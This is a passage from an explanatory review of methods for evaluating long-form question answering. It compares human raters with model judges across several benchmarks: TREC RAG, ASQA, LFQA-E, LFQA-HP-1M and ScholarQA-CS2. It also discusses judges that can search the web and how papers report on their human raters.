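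For 22 queries, the human judges labeled support from scratch. Their label matched GPT-4o's exactly in 56 percent of 6,742 cases. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published shares of each label, is about 0.33. When the labels differed, GPT-4o's was usually the more generous. In the most common disagreement, which made up 15.1 percent of all cases, GPT-4o chose partial support and the person chose no support.

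For the other 14 queries, people saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The labels then matched in 72 percent of 4,165 cases. The queries were different, so editing may not explain all of the increase. Seeing the label may have helped people find text they would have missed, or it may have persuaded them to agree. The increase came mostly from borderline cases, as disagreement between partial and no support fell to 8.5 percent. People rejected a label of full support outright about as often as before (6.3 percent of cases, compared with 5.9 percent earlier).

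The researchers then gave 537 of the disagreements to another person. Among those from the first 22 queries, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original human judge 31 percent. Some of the original judges had missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to have relied on what they already knew. Thakur and colleagues concluded that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. One extra judge is weak evidence for that, and GPT-4o made its own mistakes, such as rating a passage as partial support when it shared only the sentence's theme. Llama 3.1, another model, agreed with GPT-4o more than any person did, but that may only be because models make similar mistakes.

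The choice of judge mattered less for ranking systems against each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 for precision and 0.89 for recall when people judged from scratch. A generous judge can still rank systems correctly if it is about equally generous to all of them. But these labels are much less useful for checking whether a particular sentence has support.

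A newer model does not clearly agree with human raters any better. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored how well the retrieved text supported each answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40, even with partial credit for near misses. Similar averages can therefore hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers. Kappa for the 2024 TREC labels, with the same partial credit, is about 0.43, but the two tasks are too different to rank the models.

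*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next TREC round, which used 105 longer questions of two or three sentences each and received more than 150 submissions. Answers could have up to 400 words, and evaluators again checked each sentence against its cited document. In one task, every team received the same ranked passages, so differences in support came from the generators and not the retrievers. However, those passages were chosen to be relevant, so a generator could still write from memory and cite a passage that agreed. A second run with passages for a different question would have tested this, but none of the track's four tasks included one.

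## What has replaced the single overall verdict?

No single method has replaced the overall verdict. Researchers still ask people which answer is better, but many now also ask narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains a particular fact. Citation scores measure whether the cited sources support an answer's claims, and the 2023 expert study recommended asking narrower questions about accuracy and completeness. Scoring completeness requires deciding what a complete answer contains, which is much easier for some questions than for others.

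### Questions with a known list of answers

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) got around this difficulty by using ambiguous factual questions instead. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers because a revolution changed the ruler that year. The questions came from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset in which annotators had rewritten each ambiguous question as several precise ones, each with its own short answer. A good long answer should let a reader answer all the precise questions and understand how they are related.

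Stelmakh and colleagues hired 27 annotators to write the long answers. They did practice questions, attended a video session about their mistakes and then took a five-question exam. They received the precise questions and the short answers to them, and the software warned them if they left out a short answer. The finished set has 6,316 questions.

Evaluators can then score a system's answer in two ways. The simpler score is the share of the required short answers that occur word for word in the long answer. The other, Disambig-F1, uses a reading model, which finds the answer to a question in a given text. It reads the system's long answer and tries to answer each precise question from it. If $y_i$ is the correct short answer to precise question $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the reading model's reply and $n$ is the number of precise questions, one long answer scores

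$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_1(\hat{y}_i, y_i),$$

where $F_1$ measures the overlap in words between the two short answers, ignoring order. The researchers average this over all the questions and combine it with ROUGE-L:

$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}.$$

Because the two scores are multiplied, a system can't make up for missing facts by matching the style of the references.

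One question asks who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, and the list covers three elections. A system built on T5 answered that Rick Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that Rick Baker won in 2017. It then added that Kriseman defeated Baker in 2017.

| Required fact | Does the name occur in the answer? | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: Rick Kriseman | yes | The answer names both Baker and Kriseman as the winner |
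| 2013: Rick Kriseman | yes | Nothing about 2013 |
| 2009: Bill Foster | no | Nothing about 2009 |

The word-for-word check gives this answer two out of three, or 67 percent. A person would give it one at most. The reading model should make this kind of mistake less often, but it can also give credit for a wrong answer. If it replied "Rick Baker" for 2017, the reply would score 0.5 because it shares the word "Rick" with the correct answer.

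Neither score directly penalises the invented 2016 election, because both measure only recall, the share of required facts that the answer contains. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledged this. They relied on ROUGE-L to penalise unnecessary text, and expected false extra details to confuse the reading model.

Even so, the combined score, DR, avoids some of the failures seen on ELI5. Copying the question eight times earned a DR of 1.5, compared with 33.7 for the best system, whereas a copied question had beaten two real systems on ELI5's validation questions. T5's DR also rose from 15.7 with no documents to 33.7 with five retrieved passages.

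To test the score against human judgment, the researchers themselves compared answers from four systems and two groups of people on 45 questions, without knowing the source of each answer. They also counted how many of the precise questions each answer settled, and Disambig-F1 had a correlation of 0.99 with that count. Calculating the correlation from the averages for the six sources gives almost the same figure, so it shows how well Disambig-F1 separates sources of very different quality but provides little evidence of how well it separates similar ones.

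A list of required facts also leaves out much of what people care about. One baseline returned a whole Wikipedia passage of about 197 words, which contained 45.0 percent of the required short answers. A T5 answer of about 63 words, written from one passage, contained 33.6 percent. Raters liked the two about equally, probably because the answers in the long passage were buried among other material.

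The list of required short answers is also open to doubt. For 200 questions, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people to write answers from their own searches, without seeing the list. These answers contained only 51.8 percent of the required short answers, although raters preferred them in about three quarters of comparisons. The writers probably missed some facts, but some listed items may be interpretations that a sensible person wouldn't think to cover.

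ASQA gave up much of ELI5's size and range. It has about 6,300 questions instead of 270,000, and they ask who, when or which, rarely why or how. Two human answers to the same question are more alike in ASQA, with an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 against each other compared with 16.9 in ELI5, partly because both ASQA writers had the same list of names and dates. An explanation of jet trails has no such list. It could attribute the trail to "engine exhaust" or to "water from burning fuel", and a word-for-word check for one would miss the other.

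### Key facts from a reference answer

For questions like those, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) took the required facts from a reference answer. They are not the team that built ELI5. Their benchmark, *LFQA-E*, has 7,323 comparisons of two answers for testing automatic judges against people.

The 1,026 English questions came from the ELI5 forum and were at most six months old, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The top-ranked answer became the reference only if two annotators both accepted it as a real explanation. The 592 Chinese questions came from practice exams, with sample answers written by teachers.

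Ten raters with a relevant background compared the answers. They extracted the key facts from the reference, checked which of those facts each answer contained, and chose the more complete answer or declared a tie. Each rater first had to reach 90 percent consistency with the researchers' labels on 35 trial records. Two raters independently made each comparison, which took about seven minutes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.65.

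If chance agreement was between a third and a half, that kappa means the raters agreed on roughly 77 to 83 percent of the comparisons. The trial therefore didn't lead to 90 percent agreement in the main task, though it measured consistency with the researchers' labels, which is slightly different.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because raters have to decide what counts as one fact. For example, an exam question might ask for the types of white blood cell and their percentages, with a reference that lists five types and a range for each. Answer A names all five types but gives no percentages, and answer B gives the name and percentage for three. If raters count only names, A wins 5 to 3. If they count names and percentages separately, B wins 6 to 5. If they count a fact only when both parts are present, B wins 3 to 0.

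The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the human answers as fuller prose. They checked 100 of the results and found an added point in only one. In the example they print, however, a student's note about serious soil erosion becomes a claim that erosion has severely depleted the land. Raters comparing "human" answers were partly judging GPT-4o's writing. The model-written answers came from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, because answers from stronger models would have been harder to tell apart and so more expensive to rate. The method may therefore work less well on the systems people most want to compare.

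The table shows how often automatic judges matched the raters, averaged over the two languages. All the judges except the length-based rule had the reference answer.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 47.7 |
| ROUGE | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 |
| o1-mini | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 |

Three other raters with doctorates scored between 73 and 80 percent on the measures reported for them. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, which was released in 2025.

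Ties account for part of the gap. GPT-4o agreed with only 9.2 percent of the raters' ties in English and 14.6 percent in Chinese, and no other model the researchers checked for this did better. GPT-4o matched 70.0 percent of the experts' choices in the 2023 study, which did not allow ties.

Other mistakes came from misreading the reference. One question was about how police find a criminal during a manhunt. GPT-4o marked down one answer for mentioning credit cards, on the grounds that the reference called this method ineffective, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards. Each answer covers roughly two of the reference's four points, so this comparison was also close.

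### Predicting votes from nine scores

In February 2026, Jahan and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with overall preferences and asking how well separate scores could predict them. They built LFQA-HP-1M from existing judgments, so most of their work went into deciding which of about 900,000 prompts were long-form questions. They counted a question as long-form if it expressed one clear need for information and took several sentences to answer, and they excluded requests for advice or opinions.

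Five students labelled two sets of 100 prompts, and Llama 4 then applied the definition to the whole collection. On the second set, about 92 percent of the prompts Llama 4 accepted were long-form questions by the students' majority vote, but Llama 4 found only 59 percent of the long-form questions. The finished dataset has about 300,000 questions, and Llama 4 probably discarded many others that belonged in it.

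The nine scores cover specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. A grammar checker produced one of them, and language models produced most of the others. The conciseness score measures the density of content words in an answer. The completeness prompt was about 70 percent accurate in a test on biomedical questions, so some of these scores are rough.

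Jahan and colleagues used logistic regression to predict preferences between two answers. The model gives each quality a weight, adds up each answer's weighted scores, and converts the difference between the two totals into a probability, using the same formula as WebGPT's reward model.

The two strongest predictors, coherence and completeness, had weights of 0.59 and 0.41, while factuality had 0.05. If the weights apply to the 1-to-5 scale that the researchers used for most scores, an answer with the top factuality score would beat one with the bottom score only 55 percent of the time, all else being equal. The same gap in coherence would give 91 percent. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, but this probably doesn't mean that people dislike relevant answers, because relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness and the model can't separate them cleanly.

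This simple model predicted 68.3 percent of the preferences in the test data. GPT-4o, which read both answers, predicted 69.4 percent, and 69.8 percent when its prompt defined the nine qualities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each predicted about 68 percent. These differences are too small to rank the judges. Nobody knows how close 70 percent is to the best possible result, because most of the preferences are forum votes, which can depend on a joke in the answer or on who posted it.

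The model judges also had faults of their own:

- When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it had chosen the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171.
- Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two points, but barely affected GPT-4o.
- Some judges preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. This happened in 4.7 percent of the tests for GPT-4o and 15.3 percent for Gemini.
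- Small misspellings, which leave a text readable, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth.

### Where rankings work and where separate scores do

Hwang and colleagues tested both kinds of judgment on much longer texts. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which systems search the scientific literature and write reports on computer science questions. A language model gives each report four scores and averages them. Two scores are for citations, and the other two are relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question, and coverage, the share of required points that the report includes.

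Another language model compiles the list of required points from a pool of candidates. In a side test, experts ranked these lists against lists written by people and lists that a model wrote from memory. The pooled lists won 70 percent of their comparisons and the human-written ones 28 percent. This is encouraging for automatic lists, but the experts judged how useful and thorough the lists looked, and a list that looks thorough can still include the wrong points.

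In the main study, five experts ranked three reports at a time by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked every set, and they agreed on 55.0 percent of the pairs. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9 percent if pairs where only one expert chose a tie get half credit. This can't be right, because even half credit on all the remaining pairs would raise agreement to only 77.5 percent. The figure would make sense if the pairs with one tie got full credit. Half credit would then give about 69 percent, slightly below the 73 percent for WebGPT's raters under the same rule.

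Agreement also depended heavily on which systems the experts compared. They agreed on 73.1 percent of pairs when comparing the best system with the worst, and on 55.3 percent when comparing the best two. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers were.

The overall rankings worked better for comparing whole systems than individual reports. The expert and automatic rankings had the same first and last of six systems, but Elicit was fifth in the expert ranking and second in the automatic one. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.40, or 0.70 without Elicit. For individual reports, it was 0.25. Averaging over many questions cancels out some of the disagreement about each question.

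Overall rankings were a poor way to check a particular score, so the researchers also had experts rate each quality separately, in two groups of questions. The experts chose the "near" questions as close to their field and wrote the "deep" questions about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often each automatic score favoured the same report as the experts.

| Automatic score | Near: experts' overall ranking (%) | Near: experts' rating of that quality (%) | Deep: experts' overall ranking (%) | Deep: experts' rating of that quality (%) |
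|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Coverage | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of the four | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

The coverage score agrees much better with the experts' ratings of coverage than with the overall rankings, where it looks useless. This suggests that the score measures coverage to some extent, but that coverage didn't decide the rankings. Citation precision showed no such improvement, perhaps because the experts had picked their own claims to check. When 15 researchers checked the same claims as the model, they agreed with it on 75 percent of citations. The groups are small, with 60 and 75 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

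Personal taste still matters when aspects of an answer are scored separately. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. The experts also weren't always sure of their own ratings. When they reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the model about relevance, they insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Otherwise they accepted the model's answer or called the difference subjective.

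### Judges that can look things up

Like the volunteers of 2021, a model judge that relies on its memory may not know whether a claim is true. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges access to web search. Their system splits each answer into individual claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches for evidence. A language model decides whether the search results support each claim, and a final step uses these findings to choose the better answer.

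To get pairs of answers with a known correct choice, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then planted errors in one of them by hand. Three human annotators without special expertise judged the same pairs.

| Judge | Matched the correct label (%) |
|---|---|
| Human annotators, ties excluded | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 63 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt, with fact-checking | 81 |
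| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78 |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, with fact-checking | 80 |

The judges with tools beat the human annotators by only about four points. The human figure leaves out the 18 percent of judgments that were ties. If each tie counted as half right, the annotators would score about 72 percent and the gap would be wider. The detailed prompt, which also told the model to write its own answer first, produced most of the improvement without any search. Fact-checking added 18 points to the weak prompt's score and two to the detailed prompt's.

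The result also doesn't show that model judges beat people in general. The human annotators weren't experts, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make on their own. Findeis and colleagues note that the system relies on a language model's reading of the search results, with no check on the web pages themselves. It could therefore accept a false claim from an unreliable page, as GopherCite's raters sometimes did. The test measured only whether the judge could tell which answer contained planted errors, and an accurate answer can still be confusing or leave out the main cause.

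### What papers say about their raters

Researchers still test automatic judges against labels supplied by people, so it matters how carefully papers describe those labels. Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed these descriptions in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (June 2026). They used keywords and language models to search 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, and found 1,891 that used human raters to evaluate long generated texts. They read 284 of these in full and used a model to extract information from the rest.

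They checked each paper for 20 items, including the number of raters, how they were recruited and paid, and how often they agreed. Most papers named the qualities they evaluated, gave the number of items rated and said something about the raters. Only around half included the raters' guidelines or explained why they chose those qualities. Papers very rarely reported statistical confidence or calculated in advance how many judgments they needed, which would have exposed the problem with the small vote counts of 2021.

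These findings probably overrate the papers, because the reviewers gave credit for any information on an item, however thin. Agreement between reviewers was moderate. In a check of only five papers, three reviewers matched the lead authors' answers on yes-or-no items 81 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

The share of papers using human evaluation has also fallen. By the review's counts, about 61 percent of papers on long generated texts used human raters in 2023, 66 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. The number using human raters still rose from 573 in 2024 to 872 in 2025, because the total number of such papers more than doubled. Mei and colleagues found that the use of model judges appears to have grown over the same period.

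### ELI5 today

Researchers still use questions from the forum, but mostly in other collections and with other scores, as in LFQA-E and ALCE. Jahan and colleagues tested their filter on 24,331 ELI5 questions from SHP-2. Llama 4 was fully confident about 20,048 of them and classed 95.9 percent of those as long-form. They reported this as the filter's accuracy, which assumes that every ELI5 question is long-form. Some of the rest may have short factual answers.

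The original dataset is harder to obtain now that Hugging Face's copy is defunct. Neither the much smaller KILT selection nor the preference data that Jahan and colleagues released can replace the full 2019 dataset and its web documents, so a team repeating the early experiments exactly would first have to find an old copy.
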